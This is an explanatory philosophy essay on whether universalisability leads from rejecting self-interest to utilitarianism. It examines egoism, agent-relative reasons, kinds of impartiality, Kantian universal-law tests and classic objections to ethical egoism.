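# From self-interest to utilitarianism: universalisability, impartiality and partiality to friends and family

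## The question and the terms it uses

Many moral philosophers hold that moral judgements are universalisable, meaning that whoever judges an act right in one case must judge it right in every relevantly similar case, whoever occupies the roles in it. Older versions of this idea appear in the Golden Rule and in Immanuel Kant's demand that people act only on principles they could will as a law for everyone. In the twentieth century, the philosophers R. M. Hare and Peter Singer argued that universalisability shows that self-interest alone cannot justify an act morally, and that it leads from there towards utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total well-being, counting everyone's equally. Philosophers dispute whether this argument succeeds and how far it allows people to favour their friends and families, as most people do and think they are right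 to do.

Singer's example, in *Practical Ethics*, is a person who has gathered some fruit and can either eat all of it or share it. Suppose the gatherer is a woman and there are hungry people nearby. The argument then runs in five steps:

1. Moral judgements are universalisable. If the gatherer judges that she may eat everything, she must accept the same judgement about anyone else in her position, including the case where someone else holds the fruit and she is the one going hungry.
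2. So self-interest alone is no moral justification. "I would enjoy it" may explain why she eats the fruit. It does not show that eating it is right.
3. So everyone's interests count equally. Interests are what benefits or harms someone; Singer uses the word broadly, for whatever a person desires, so far as that person's other desires allow. The gatherer's hunger weighs exactly as much as the same hunger in anybody else.
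4. So we ought to maximise the total satisfaction of those interests. Probably that means sharing, though Singer notes that people who can count on a share of what others gather may stop gathering.
5. So special ties matter only through their effects on that total. If one of the hungry children is the gatherer's daughter, she should feed that child first only if doing so raises the total, perhaps because a mother's neglect hurts more than a stranger's.

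Four of the five steps begin with "so", and a person can accept what comes before each of these and deny the step itself. Someone who believes that all people should look after themselves, and who still believes it when she imagines herself hungry and another person holding the fruit, accepts step 1 and denies step 2 (philosophers disagree about whether she can do so consistently). The principle that whoever gathered the fruit may keep it is more than a plea of self-interest, since it covers every gatherer, but it conflicts with step 3 because it lets the gatherer keep the fruit however hungry the others are. Singer grants that ideals such as individual rights and justice are universal in the required sense, and that some versions of them are incompatible with utilitarianism. Someone could also accept step 3 and deny step 4 by giving equal hunger equal weight and then drawing lots for the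 fruit, without asking which division would satisfy the most desire.

The last inference, from step 4 to step 5, is the strongest. If step 4 states everything a person ought to do, step 5 follows directly. People who accept some form of step 4 but deny step 5 treat step 4 either as one duty among several, alongside duties to children and friends, or as a test for general rules rather than single acts.

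### The four parts of utilitarianism

Step 4 brings in several ideas at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes classic utilitarianism as a complex combination of many distinct claims, although it looks simple. *Types of Utilitarianism*, a textbook chapter co-written by the philosopher Richard Chappell, identifies four claims that all utilitarians share.

Consequentialism is the view that the right act is the one with the best outcome. Suppose a woman gathering fruit has promised a neighbour half of it. A consequentialist thinks the promise itself gives her no reason to share. Breaking it is wrong when it leaves the neighbour hungry or makes people less ready to trust each other, but she should break it if that would save a life. Deontologists disagree, because they think morality consists at least partly of rules or duties that hold whatever the results.

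Consequentialism leaves open what makes an outcome good. Utilitarians add welfarism, the view that an outcome's value depends entirely on the well-being of the individuals in it. Egalitarians reject this if they think inequality is bad in itself, even when it benefits some people and harms nobody. So does anyone who thinks the fruit tree is worth preserving for its beauty, apart from anyone's enjoyment of it. Utilitarians also disagree about what well-being is. Classical utilitarians identify it with happiness, or the balance of good experiences over bad, while Singer refers to interests in the broad sense given in step 3.

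Aggregationism is the claim that the value of an outcome is the sum of the value of the lives in it. On this view, improving five lives by some amount is five times as good as improving one life by that amount. It follows that preventing some number of mild headaches, perhaps an enormous number, would be better than saving one person's life. Many who reject aggregationism do so because of cases like this.

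The remaining part is equal weight, the view that a given amount of well-being is equally valuable no matter whose it is. Utilitarians apply this regardless of nationality, sex, place, time or even species.

Only this last part is a form of impartiality. The other three allow a person to favour somebody. An egoist can agree that outcomes decide what is right, that only well-being makes them better or worse, and that amounts of well-being add up (over the egoist's own lifetime, say), and still give everyone else's well-being a weight of zero. Someone can also treat people impartially and reject the other three parts. For example, a person who holds that everyone has the same right not to be killed, and that no total of benefits overrides it, is impartial without being a utilitarian.

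### Egoism and two kinds of reason

Egoism is the view that each person ought to do, or has most reason to do, what best serves that person's own interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) distinguishes two versions. Ethical egoism holds that a person morally ought to perform an act if and only if it maximises that person's self-interest, and because it does. Rational egoism is the same claim without the restriction to the moral "ought". The "because" matters in both. Someone who believes that God rewards every good deed may expect right acts always to serve her interests, but she is an egoist only if she thinks that is what makes them right.

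Psychological egoism, by contrast, is the claim that each person in fact has only one ultimate aim, their own welfare. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism* classes it as an empirical claim about the motives people have, as opposed to those they ought to have, and adds that few major philosophers have explicitly held it; Thomas Hobbes and Jeremy Bentham are the usual examples. Suppose the gatherer shares the fruit, apparently out of kindness. A psychological egoist will look for a hidden motive, such as a wish for gratitude or a good reputation. An ethical egoist can accept that she was simply kind and conclude that she acted wrongly if sharing left her worse off. The five steps concern what people ought to do, so the view that conflicts with them is normative egoism, whether ethical or rational.

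Egoism and utilitarianism also give people different kinds of reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* explains the difference with a phone call. I have a reason to phone a friend because the call would make her happy. But which principle lies behind that reason? There are two candidates, in which *p* stands for any person and *A* for any act:

- If *A* will make someone happy, *p* has a reason to promote *A*.
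- If *A* will make *p*'s friend happy, *p* has a reason to promote *A*.

On the first principle, it is incidental that she is my friend. If calling a stranger would produce as much happiness, I have just as much reason to call the stranger. The reason is agent-neutral because the condition after "if" does not refer back to the person who has the reason. On the second principle, the friendship is essential. The condition refers to *p*, the person who has the reason, so the reason is agent-relative. Thomas Nagel drew the distinction in 1970 under the names "objective" and "subjective", and Derek Parfit introduced the present terms in 1984. In Parfit's account, an agent-neutral theory gives everyone the same aims, while an agent-relative theory gives different people different aims. Utilitarianism is agent-neutral because it gives everyone the aim of making total well-being as great as possible.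 Egoism is agent-relative because each person's aim is their own welfare.

Agent-relative reasons need not be selfish. A mother who goes without fruit so that her daughter can eat acts on an agent-relative reason and sacrifices something for it. Agent-relative principles can also apply to everyone. The principle about friends holds for every value of *p*, so it applies as widely as the principle about happiness.

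A theory can also value family life highly and still be agent-neutral, as David McNaughton and Piers Rawling show in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological ethics* (2011). If we all share the aim of maximising parental care in the world, I ought to neglect my own children whenever doing so would lead other parents to give more care than mine lose. If the duty is instead agent-relative, I am to care for my children and you for yours, and I may not neglect mine to increase the total.

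### What impartiality means

The American philosopher Bernard Gert defined impartiality relative to a respect, *R*, and a group, *G*. A person is impartial in respect *R* with regard to *G* exactly when their actions in that respect are not influenced at all by which members of *G* gain or lose. People often call someone impartial without specifying either, but on Gert's definition the description means nothing until both are specified.

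The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) gives the example of a university professor who has five children and sits on a hiring committee. She may be impartial among her children in the care she gives them, yet thoroughly partial to them over other people's children in that same respect. She may also be impartial among the job candidates, but the two practices have little in common. She judges the candidates by merit, whereas she gives her children equal care and protection regardless of merit.

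In this sense impartiality need not be moral, or even good. Someone who picks an accountant on friends' recommendations may be impartial among the local accountants with respect to age and sex, simply because they want a competent one. A father who tosses a coin to decide which of his two sons inherits an heirloom is impartial between them, but the toss is wrong if he has already promised the heirloom to one of them. The equal weight that utilitarians give to everyone's well-being is a very demanding kind of impartiality. In Gert's terms, the respect is everything a person does, and the group is everyone whose well-being is at stake, including the agent.

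Brad Hooker's *When Is Impartiality Morally Appropriate?* distinguishes three places where impartiality might operate: in applying moral rules, in deciding what to do on each occasion, and in choosing the rules themselves.

Hooker departs from Gert on what it means to apply a rule impartially. Gert's formula suits a rule against lying, under which it makes no difference who gains from the lie. But it fits badly with a rule that the members of a joint enterprise should divide the product in proportion to their contributions, because under that rule some people should get more than others. On Hooker's account, a person applies a rule impartially when she is guided only by the distinctions the rule makes relevant. He imagines Ivan, who hands out rewards for contribution and ranks strength above planning. "Contribution" is vague enough to allow that ranking, but Ivan is not applying the rule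 impartially, because he chose the ranking out of a preference for strong people over clever ones. On the same account, a person can impartially apply a rule that itself favours friends and family, such as the rule that one should spend one's own time on them when a stranger would gain about as much from it.

Impartiality in deciding each act is a much stronger demand. Hooker calls it impartial benevolence as a direct guide. In everyday decisions, equal benefits count equally, whether they go to oneself or to anyone else, and nothing else counts. People who lived this way would keep giving away money, time and effort as long as others gained at least slightly more than the givers lost. They might still do more for their families than for strangers, because they know better what their families need, but they would help a stranger instead whenever they were sure the stranger would gain a little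 more. Hooker thinks this attitude is right for some official roles, such as running the UN's World Food Programme, but even there only within limits set by prohibitions on things like murder and fraud.

Impartiality in choosing rules concerns why someone favours one moral code over another. Hooker's Stephan campaigns for a set of rules because they will benefit his own group. Once the rules are in force, he may apply them with complete fairness, even when a case goes against his group, but his choice of them was still partial. Conversely, Hooker holds that an adequate moral theory assesses rules by an impartial principle, and that the rules which pass will leave considerable scope for partiality. The gatherer who gives the last of the fruit to her daughter rather than to a slightly hungrier child is partial in that act, but she may also be applying, without favouritism, a rule that an impartial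 judge would choose for all parents.

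## What it means for a moral judgement to be universalisable

In its plainest form, step 1 is hard to deny. If Anna thinks it wrong for Ben to break a promise to her, but not for her to break the same promise to him, she has made a mistake in reasoning, as Baron argues in *Richard M. Hare* (2023). But the word "universalisable" also suggests several things that step 1 does not include.

Universality is different from generality. "Do not lie" is a general principle because it is simple and covers a great many cases. A principle is universal if it refers to no particular individual, and Hare pointed out that a very specific principle can meet that condition. Baron explains that, on Hare's view, the principle behind a decision about whether to torture an informant may mention how likely torture is to produce information that nobody could get otherwise, how many lives the information might save,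 and what lasting harm the informant would suffer. It may also mention any other feature that could change the verdict, even in an imaginary case, but not who the informant is. Someone who approves of the torture on these grounds must therefore accept that others should torture her if she is ever in the informant's situation.

A universalisable judgement does not have to hold in all circumstances. In *About Ethics*, the opening chapter of *Practical Ethics*, Singer grants that lying is normally wrong but thinks it right to lie to the Gestapo about a Jewish family hiding in one's attic. Universalising that judgement means accepting that anyone in the same situation should lie. The judgement does not extend to lies about one's age, since those cases differ in ways that matter. Which differences matter is itself a moral question, and two people can answer it differently even if both universalise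 faithfully.

Universalisability is also weaker than equal concern for everyone. It brings one kind of impartiality, because someone who universalises judges her own acts by the standard she applies to other people's, but that standard may heavily favour some people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an elitist who believes that the powerful have many rights that ordinary people lack, and that anyone judging correctly would agree. He treats like cases alike if he accepts that he would lose those rights if he lost his power. A father who puts his own children first also treats like cases alike if he thinks other fathers should do the same.

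### Mackie's three stages

The Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie, in his book *Ethics* (1977), separated three stages of universalising, each more demanding than the one before.

At the first stage of universalisation, people ignore who is who. The fact that Anna and Ben are different people is a merely numerical difference, and it cannot justify judging them differently. Christian Ethics Today's *If It's Right for You Is It Right for Me* repeats Mackie's example of an ascetic who refuses himself certain indulgences but does not condemn them in others. He fails to universalise if he thinks the indulgences morally wrong for him but can point to nothing that sets him apart, such as a vow. A strong man who believes in rigorous competition and the survival of the fittest does universalise at this stage, even though he is strong himself, because his principle is that the strong should win, whoever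 they are.

At the second stage people put themselves in the other person's place. The strong man has to imagine being weak under ruthless competition, and ask whether he would accept the principle then. This stops him from choosing a principle just because it favours his own strength. But he still judges by his own tastes and ideals. If he admires struggle for its own sake, he may honestly say that he would rather lose a fight than live on charity.

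At the third stage he takes on the other person's tastes and ideals as well. If the weak man wants security and sees nothing admirable in struggle, the strong man must look for a principle acceptable in light of those values as well as his own. David Wiggins similarly distinguished two senses of being in someone's "position". Ring (1993), in *Towards an Adequate Theory of Universalizability*, explains that the thin sense covers only a person's external situation, while the strong sense also includes their desires and values. Wiggins thought that a test based on imagining oneself in other people's positions must use the strong sense.

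Mackie thought the meaning of moral words makes merely numerical differences, such as being one person rather than another, irrelevant. He did not think it also requires people to give weight to tastes and ideals they reject. Someone who condemns bullfighting and gives no weight to the spectators' love of it is using the word "wrong" correctly. Even a rule that is part of the meaning of moral words binds only those who use them, so a strong man who stops calling his conduct right and takes what he can breaks no rule of language.

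### Three readings of the requirement

Mackie's stages concern how far a judge must set aside her own point of view. Philosophers also disagree about what counts as success in universalising a judgement, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out three possible answers.

On the sincerity reading, a person universalises her judgement if she sincerely regards it as correct from every perspective, so that everyone ought to agree with it, whether or not they do. David Hume noticed this feature of moral talk in the eighteenth century. If someone calls a man his enemy, his hearers can accept this without becoming the man's enemies too, but if he calls the man depraved, he expects them to think so as well.

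On the more demanding every-position reading, a judgement is universalisable only if the judge endorses it now and would still endorse it from any other position in the case. This depends on her psychology, that is, on what she would in fact think if she were the victim or a bystander.

Kant made it a matter of logic. On his reading a judgement passes if a person can will it as a universal law without contradiction, and the result should be the same for every rational being, whatever each of them happens to want. He applied the test to maxims, a maxim being the principle on which a person takes herself to be acting. His best-known example is a man who needs money and thinks of borrowing it with a promise to repay that he knows he cannot keep. The test goes like this:

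1. State the maxim: "When I need money, I will get it by falsely promising to repay."
2. Imagine that this is a law of nature, so that everyone who needs money does the same.
3. Ask whether the man can will that world and at the same time will to act on his maxim in it.

If everyone made false promises to repay loans, nobody could borrow money by making one, because nobody would believe it. Commentators call this a contradiction in conception, since Kant thought that a maxim of making such promises could not even be conceived as a universal law. Other maxims produce a contradiction in the will. A world in which nobody helps anybody else is conceivable, but Kant held that no one can will it, because anyone may come to need help and would then want it. He connected contradictions in conception with strict duties, such as the duty not to make false promises, and contradictions in the will with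 wider ones, such as the duty to help people in need.

### The racist and the creditor

A man might believe that the well-being of people of one race matters less than everybody else's, and that his own well-being would matter less too if he turned out to belong to that race. On the sincerity reading, his judgement is universalisable, because he thinks it correct from every perspective, including that of the people it harms, and makes no exception for himself.

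The rule almost certainly fails on the every-position reading. This reading asks whether he would accept the rule if he belonged to the despised race and lived under that treatment. His present assurance that he would is poor evidence, because he risks nothing by giving it. The result still depends on psychology, though. If a racist society had taught its victims to believe in their own inferiority, he might endorse the rule from their position too, and then it would pass. Hare, whose own test is close to this reading, thought that people who fully imagined the victims' situation would not want such treatment for themselves, and he called someone who endorses the rule regardless a fanatic.

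Kant's test gives no clear answer. Suppose the man's maxim is to keep people of that race in subjection to profit from their labour. He can imagine a world in which everyone outside the race does the same, and in that world he still profits. In a passage that Baron quotes, Hare reports the common objection that such a maxim is "formally universal, and internally consistent". A Kantian might reply that the result is supposed to be the same for every rational will, so members of the despised race must be able to will the law too, and they cannot. But requiring that everyone can will the law from every position is much more demanding than requiring that this man can will it without contradicting himself, and a Kantian has to explain why the more demanding standard is the right one.

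Wiggins describes a creditor who, out of generosity, releases a debtor from his debt. Nobody thinks this wrong, so a test that forbids it is a bad test. The sincerity reading permits it, since the creditor can readily think that anyone in her position may do the same. The every-position reading may not permit it. The debtor would endorse the release, but suppose the creditor's son was hoping to inherit the money and thinks she should have collected it. If she had his position and his desires, she might think so too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there are few if any moral judgements that a person would endorse from every position she might occupy.

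Kant's test also seems to go wrong with the maxim of forgiving debts. If all creditors released their debtors, nobody would lend money expecting to get it back, and soon there would be no debts left to forgive. The maxim therefore appears to undermine itself, just as the maxim of false promising does.

### Thin and thick requirements

The reading that handles the creditor correctly therefore fails to rule out the racist's judgement, while the readings that might rule it out risk getting the creditor's case wrong. *Universalizability, Needs, and Moral Judgements* (Dowling 1990) describes the underlying problem by distinguishing formal from material versions of universalisability. A formal version yields moral conclusions only when combined with some other moral statement. For example, it implies that if lying is wrong for Ben then it is wrong for Anna, but not that lying is wrong for Ben.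 Most philosophers hold a formal version. Dowling objects that moral abominations satisfy it, and that contradictory judgements satisfy it equally well, since "everyone ought to help strangers" and "nobody ought to help strangers" are both universal. Even "one ought not to look at hedgehogs by moonlight" could count as a moral judgement.

A material version of universalisability would yield moral conclusions by itself or with the help of non-moral facts alone, but it needs a source for its content. Dowling proposes human needs. If a need gives one person a reason to act, then any rational person must judge that it gives the same reason to everyone who has the need. This view is attractive, but it is a claim about what matters, and consistency alone doesn't require anyone to accept it. One problem Dowling lists for theories of need is that some needs may be harmful or destructive, and separating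 these from the worthy ones seems to require moral considerations of another kind.

Wiggins found a similar gap in the every-position reading. No principle is likely to win everybody's endorsement, so the judge has to look for a compromise between conflicting desires, which means deciding how much each should count. As Ring reports the argument, a judge who decides this fairly will draw on ideas about desert or about which interests are worthy, and those ideas come from morality itself. Wiggins concluded that universalising can clarify, correct and extend a morality people already have, but cannot create one from nothing. Hare disagreed, and his method of weighing preferences by their strength is the most developed attempt to fill the gap.

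On the thin reading, step 1 provides no grounds for objecting to the strong man, or to a gatherer who thinks all gatherers may keep their fruit. Deriving equal weight for everyone's interests from step 1 requires a thicker reading. Step 1 itself then needs a defence, because agreeing that like cases deserve like judgements does not commit people to the thicker reading. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most moral philosophers doubt that such a demanding impartiality can be derived from an essentially formal requirement.

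### Korsgaard's and Herman's replies

The American philosophers Christine Korsgaard and Barbara Herman have tried to give Kant's test the defence it needs. They hope to avoid adding a moral premise by looking for content in what it is to act at all, which even the racist does. Korsgaard (1985) explicitly requires this in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, because Kant's attempt to show that immoral conduct is irrational would be circular if the test relied on an idea of rationality that already included morality.

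Korsgaard distinguishes three kinds of contradiction that Kant might have had in mind. In a logical contradiction, the act becomes inconceivable once everyone does it. In a teleological contradiction, the act conflicts with a natural purpose or with a harmony of human purposes. In a practical contradiction, the kind she defends, the act would stop achieving its purpose if everyone used it for that purpose. She argues mainly from Kant's claim that whoever wills an end also wills the necessary means within their power. To will an end, as opposed to wishing for it, is to see oneself as bringing it about, and that already involves using means. The lying borrower wills to get money by a false promise, but he also wills a world in which false promises get nobody any money, so he wills the defeat of his own purpose.

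This answers an old objection by Hegel, who said that Kant had found no contradiction in a world without deposits or promises, and so had merely assumed that such practices should exist. Korsgaard replies that the borrower himself wants the practice to exist, because he plans to use it. The test detects plans that work only because most other people do not follow them.

Korsgaard's reading also helps the creditor. F. H. Bradley had argued that Kant's test would condemn "succour the poor", because if everyone did so there would be no poor left to succour. Korsgaard answers that the purpose of helping the poor is to relieve them, and a world without poverty achieves that purpose better. The same answer fits a creditor who wants to free her debtor from a burden, since a world without debts has no such burdens. If she also wants people in need to be able to borrow, universal forgiveness would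 frustrate that aim. But she can then adopt a narrower maxim that would allow lending to continue, such as forgiving debts when the debtor cannot pay and she can spare the money.

But the racist can narrow his maxim too, by writing race into it. Korsgaard's partial defence against this is that a maxim must include the agent's reason. She rejects as badly formed a philosopher's example of a mother whose maxim is to kill any baby weighing under six pounds, because low weight is not recognisable as a reason for killing. If the racist's reason is really profit, then race only picks out his victims, and the maxim to test is that of subjugating people for profit. If everyone acted on that maxim, he would be in danger too. Korsgaard argues similarly against murdering a rival for a job, because anyone who wants the job also wants to be secure in it, and nobody is secure where rivals routinely kill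 each other. But she concedes that killing from hatred or revenge is much harder to rule out this way, because a killer who wants only the death gets what he wants even if everyone does likewise. The same is true of a racist who acts from hatred. For such cases she turns to another of Kant's formulas, which forbids treating people merely as means.

Arthur Schopenhauer and Henry Sidgwick both read Kant's argument against the maxim of never helping anyone as an appeal to prudence. They took him to be saying that a person should want others to help because she may need help herself. On that reading, the duty to help would depend on a person's circumstances and tolerance for risk, and a rich, healthy gambler might reasonably prefer a world without help. *Herman and Mutual Aid (I)* (2012), a blog post about Herman's 1984 essay on the argument, describes her alternative, which does not depend on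 the odds of needing help. People pursue their ends by using their own powers, things, and the services of others. No human being can give up certain ends, which Kant called true needs, and human powers are too limited to guarantee meeting them alone. So a human being cannot rationally will a world in which help is unavailable, however unlikely she is to need it.

Herman considers a "negative Stoic", who offers to abandon any end that would require other people's help. This person must value independence above everything else, and may even need help to keep to the plan when temptation is strong. The post's author finds this suggestive but inconclusive, and doubts that the argument ever becomes fully independent of prudence. The argument also leaves open who must get help. A racist can accept that he needs help and still will a law under which people help everyone except the despised race,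 because he would still be helped. A test in which nobody knew their own race would stop him. John Rawls interpreted Kant in a similar way, with people choosing behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they are. Herman rejects that interpretation, partly because she thinks it turns the argument back into one about risk, and partly because Kant's test applies to maxims as people actually hold them.

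In a later essay she extended the test to violence. *Murder and Violence in Kantian Ethics* outlines her view that universal deception or coercion would leave people unable to act reliably for reasons of their own, and so would conflict with the conditions of having a will at all. Subjugation is coercion, so this comes closer to what the racist does wrong. Yet a world that coerces only one race leaves his own will intact. Herman's further claim that wrongdoers fail to give rational agency its correct value does condemn him, provided rational agency has that value in everyone who possesses it. Many people will accept this claim, but it concerns the worth of persons, so someone who relies on it has put a good deal of morality into step 1. It does not obviously lead towards utilitarianism either, since valuing each person's power to decide is different from adding up the satisfaction of their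 desires.

Bagnoli (2021), in *The Practical Significance of Kant's Categorical Imperative*, reports an overwhelming consensus that the universal law formula fails as a procedure for deciding which acts are right. Ramsauer, in *Kant's Derivation of Imperatives of Duty*, argues that Kant cared remarkably little about providing such a procedure, and mainly wanted to show that ordinary moral imperatives already presuppose the form he had described. Ramsauer's reading may clear Kant of having built a faulty test, but it doesn't help someone who hopes to learn from universalisability alone whether the gatherer may keep her fruit.

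## Whether universalisability rules out egoism

Singer's example for step 2 in *Practical Ethics* is Macbeth, who murders King Duncan to take his throne and admits that only "vaulting ambition" drives him to it. Singer thinks this is no ethical justification at all, not even a weak one. If Macbeth had said he did it "so that I can end the reign of a cruel tyrant", he would have been lying, because Shakespeare's Duncan is a gentle king, but he would have been offering the right sort of reason. Singer argues that someone who defends an act ethically has to address a larger audience, and so cannot point only to what they gain from it.

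Most people will agree that Macbeth's ambition does not morally justify killing Duncan. But suppose he says that everyone ought to do whatever best serves their own interests, and that killing Duncan best serves his. This principle applies to Duncan as much as to him. If appealing to it counts as a moral justification, step 2 rules out very little, because anyone who cannot justify an act by self-interest alone can add this principle to their argument. To get from step 1 to step 3, Singer also needs a reason to reject the principle.

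### Which egoists can universalise

A man who believes that everyone ought to serve *his* interests cannot universalise his judgement, because the principle behind it refers to him. Teaching notes from Lander University compare this belief to solipsism, the belief that only one's own mind exists, since nobody can justify a doctrine that applies to just one person. If he replaces his name with a description that happens to fit only him, such as "the man with a scar on his left thumb", he must agree to serve anyone else who has such a scar, and to lose his privileges if his own heals.

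The universal egoist believes that each person ought to serve their own interests. This principle refers to no particular person and applies equally to everyone in relevantly similar circumstances, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts ethical egoism as universalisable. It passes the first stage of universalisation in Mackie's account, as does the strong man's belief in competition.

Some people who recommend self-interest are not really egoists. In a 1957 paper, the Australian philosopher Brian Medlin described "hypothetical" egoists, who want everyone to look after themselves because they expect everyone to be better off that way. Hauptli (2013) explains in *Lecture Supplement on Medlin's "Ultimate Principles and Ethical Egoism"* that Medlin thought such people were probably utilitarians without knowing it. If they learned that people did better by helping each other, they would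 have to change their advice. A "categorical" egoist believes, for no further reason, that people ought to look after themselves. Only this kind of egoist has a moral view that competes with utilitarianism.

A categorical egoist need not behave badly. Someone who breaks promises whenever it benefits him will soon find that nobody accepts his promises, so he has a selfish reason to keep most of them. Egoism differs most clearly from ordinary morality in how it treats people who can neither return help nor punish someone for withholding it. If a stranger is drowning, and neither he nor anyone watching could ever reward or punish the egoist, the egoist may have no duty to pull him out, even if that would only mean getting a sleeve wet.

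On the every-position reading of universalisability, the egoist must also consider this case from the drowning person's position. He would certainly want to be rescued, but the reading concerns what he would *judge*, and he could still judge that the person on the bank has no duty to rescue him. Probably few people would maintain that judgement while drowning, though anyone who did would not be contradicting himself.

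So philosophers in the 1960s and 1970s produced many arguments that egoism itself is inconsistent. Tilley (2023), in *On an Alleged Refutation of Ethical Egoism*, describes a long-standing consensus that all of them failed.

### Baier's two candidates

In *The Moral Point of View* (1958), Kurt Baier imagined two candidates, B and K, for the presidency of a country. Only one can win, and each would gain from the other's death. Baier's argument runs roughly as follows:

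1. It is in B's interest to kill K, and in K's interest to stop him.
2. If ethical egoism is true, B therefore ought to kill K, and K ought to stop him.
3. It is wrong to prevent people from doing what they ought to do.
4. So it is wrong for K to stop B, although it is also what K ought to do. The same act is both wrong and not wrong, which is a contradiction.

The egoist can reject the third premise. According to lecture notes from Southern Illinois University Edwardsville, an egoist holds that stopping the other man is right if it serves one's own interest, even though it prevents him from doing his duty. Egoism leads to the contradiction only when combined with a principle about interference that no egoist has reason to accept.

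Richmond Campbell's 1972 argument does without this principle. It relies on the claim that if two people each ought to do something in a situation, it must be logically possible for both to do it. B cannot kill K if K prevents him, so egoism gives them duties that they cannot both carry out. Tilley regards this as the most challenging of the refutations and answers it with a story about Mel, who is about to climb a mountain. If Mel reaches the peak, his proud mother will give two million dollars to worthy charities. If Nell sneaks the climbing gear out of his backpack, his anxious father will give thirty million. Mel knows that Nell will not do this, so he ought to climb, because nothing else he can do would achieve as much. Nell ought to stop him, because she could bring about the larger gift, but they cannot both do what they ought.

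Nothing in the story depends on egoism, since utilitarians and most other moral theorists would reach the same verdicts about Mel and Nell. Tilley concludes that if Campbell's argument refuted egoism, a version of it would also refute act utilitarianism, which applies utilitarianism directly to each act. The argument is therefore of little use to anyone who wants to rule out egoism in order to reach step 4.

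Baier's example may still give a less formal reason to deny that egoism is a moral theory. Many people think that morality exists partly to settle conflicts of interest, and egoism gives B and K no common answer to theirs. But an egoist can dispute that a moral theory must settle such conflicts, and universalisability doesn't require it to, since a principle can apply to everybody without settling their quarrels.

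### Medlin's lecture to Tom, Dick and Harry

Medlin pointed out that an egoist who persuades other people seems to break his own rule, because they will then pursue their own advantage at his expense. The egoist might reply that he enjoys lecturing more than he fears the results. Medlin thought this a weak defence, since it would allow him to teach egoism only on special occasions. A more obvious answer is that the egoist should keep quiet about his belief, which can be true even if it is imprudent to spread.

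Medlin's main argument depends on his view that ultimate moral principles do not state facts. Whoever asserts one expresses his own desires and tries to produce similar desires in his hearers. Suppose Medlin tells Tom, Dick and Harry that everyone should look after their own interests regardless of anyone else's. He is expressing a wish that Tom should come out on top, together with indifference to Dick, Harry and himself. He is also expressing a wish that Dick should come out on top, together with indifference to Tom, Harry and himself, and likewise for Harry and himself. They cannot all come out on top, and he both cares and does not care about each of them. Medlin concluded that nobody can use such inconsistent desires as an ultimate guide to conduct.

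John Hospers replied in 1961 that the egoist can hope for something slightly different, that each of them will *try* to come out on top. This hope is consistent, since a spectator who supports neither side can enjoy watching both play hard. Hospers imagined an egoist who finds life more exciting when everyone plays this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reply separates judging from wanting altogether. I can think that my opponent would be wise to adopt a certain strategy, and that she ought to if she wants to beat me, while hoping that she doesn't. Medlin's argument therefore works only if judging that people ought to do something involves wanting them to do it. Hare held a related view of moral judgements, and his derivation of utilitarianism depends on it.

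Even so, an egoist who never recommends her view, never blames anyone for violating it and never appeals to it to justify herself has an odd sort of morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that this may disqualify egoism as a moral theory, without making it inconsistent. The egoist can then retreat to rational egoism. This is a small concession, since few ethical egoists think that anything other than egoism determines what they have most reason to do. *Decline of Egoism* also describes milder positions. A "veto egoist" thinks that an act is rational only if nothing else would serve one's interests better, and a dualist thinks that reasons of morality and reasons of self-interest are equally fundamental. If step 2 is only about what counts as a *moral* justification, it gives none of these people a reason to change their minds.

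### Moore on "my own good"

G. E. Moore's objection applies to rational egoism too. In the "Hedonism" chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), he declared that "no more complete and thorough refutation of any theory could be desired". Moore accepted that my pleasure or my possession of something can belong to me, but he thought its goodness cannot, any more than a thing can exist for one person only. So when I call something "my own good", I can only mean that it is good absolutely that I should have it. In that case, everyone else has as much reason to aim at my having it as I do.

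Moore then applied this analysis to the egoist's claim that each person's happiness is the only thing that person should ultimately aim at. On his analysis, the claim means that Anna's happiness is the only good thing, that Ben's happiness is also the only good thing, and so on for everybody, which is a contradiction. Sidgwick, who thought egoism rational, had said that a person's own happiness might be the ultimate end *for him*. Moore replied that the words "for him" only add confusion. He argued that either a man's happiness is good in itself, and so is part of what everyone should want, or it is not good at all, and he has no reason to pursue it.

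An egoist can avoid the phrase "my own good" and say that each person ought to maximise their own happiness. She can also keep the phrase and deny Moore's analysis. J. L. Mackie argued that "good for me" is a separate concept, which gives reasons to me but not to everyone. People seem to use the phrase this way. A burglar who says that a faulty alarm was good for him is not claiming that the world is better because he got in.

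C. D. Broad's answer, published in 1930, concedes more to Moore. Broad's egoist grants that equally pleasant states of mind are equally good, whoever has them, but holds that each of us is properly concerned only with those in our own mind. To refute this, Moore needs the premise that everyone ought to promote whatever is good. He does assert it, writing that an act can be justified only if by it "the greatest possible amount of what is good absolutely should be realised". But this is the consequentialist claim in step 4, and, as Broad noted, deontologists reject it too.

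Moore's argument is more persuasive about pain. If my toothache gives me a reason to see a dentist, the reason seems to come from how toothache feels, not from its being mine, and other people's toothaches feel the same. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to relieve other people's pain. But this is a claim about what makes pain matter, and an egoist can deny it and still universalise.

### Rachels and the comparison with racism

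The American philosopher James Rachels argued that egoism is arbitrary in the way that racism is. He held that we may treat people differently only if some factual difference between them justifies it, and that racists cannot point to any such difference between the races. An egoist puts his own interests before everybody else's, but other people feel hunger and are harmed by it just as he is, so Rachels concluded that he cannot justify this preference either.

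The comparison is inexact, because a racist usually thinks that one race is superior and that everybody should recognise this, whereas the universal egoist does not think himself superior to anyone and expects other people to put themselves first too. Rachels could answer that a bias is no less arbitrary when everybody shares it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who wants to maximise the welfare of blue-eyed people only. "Because I like blue eyes" is a poor defence, so the egoist cannot simply say that he prefers himself. His better reply is that some distinctions need no further defence. If I explain that I took a job because it would make me better off, people don't normally ask why that matters. Sidgwick similarly thought the distinction between one person and another too fundamental to dismiss as arbitrary.

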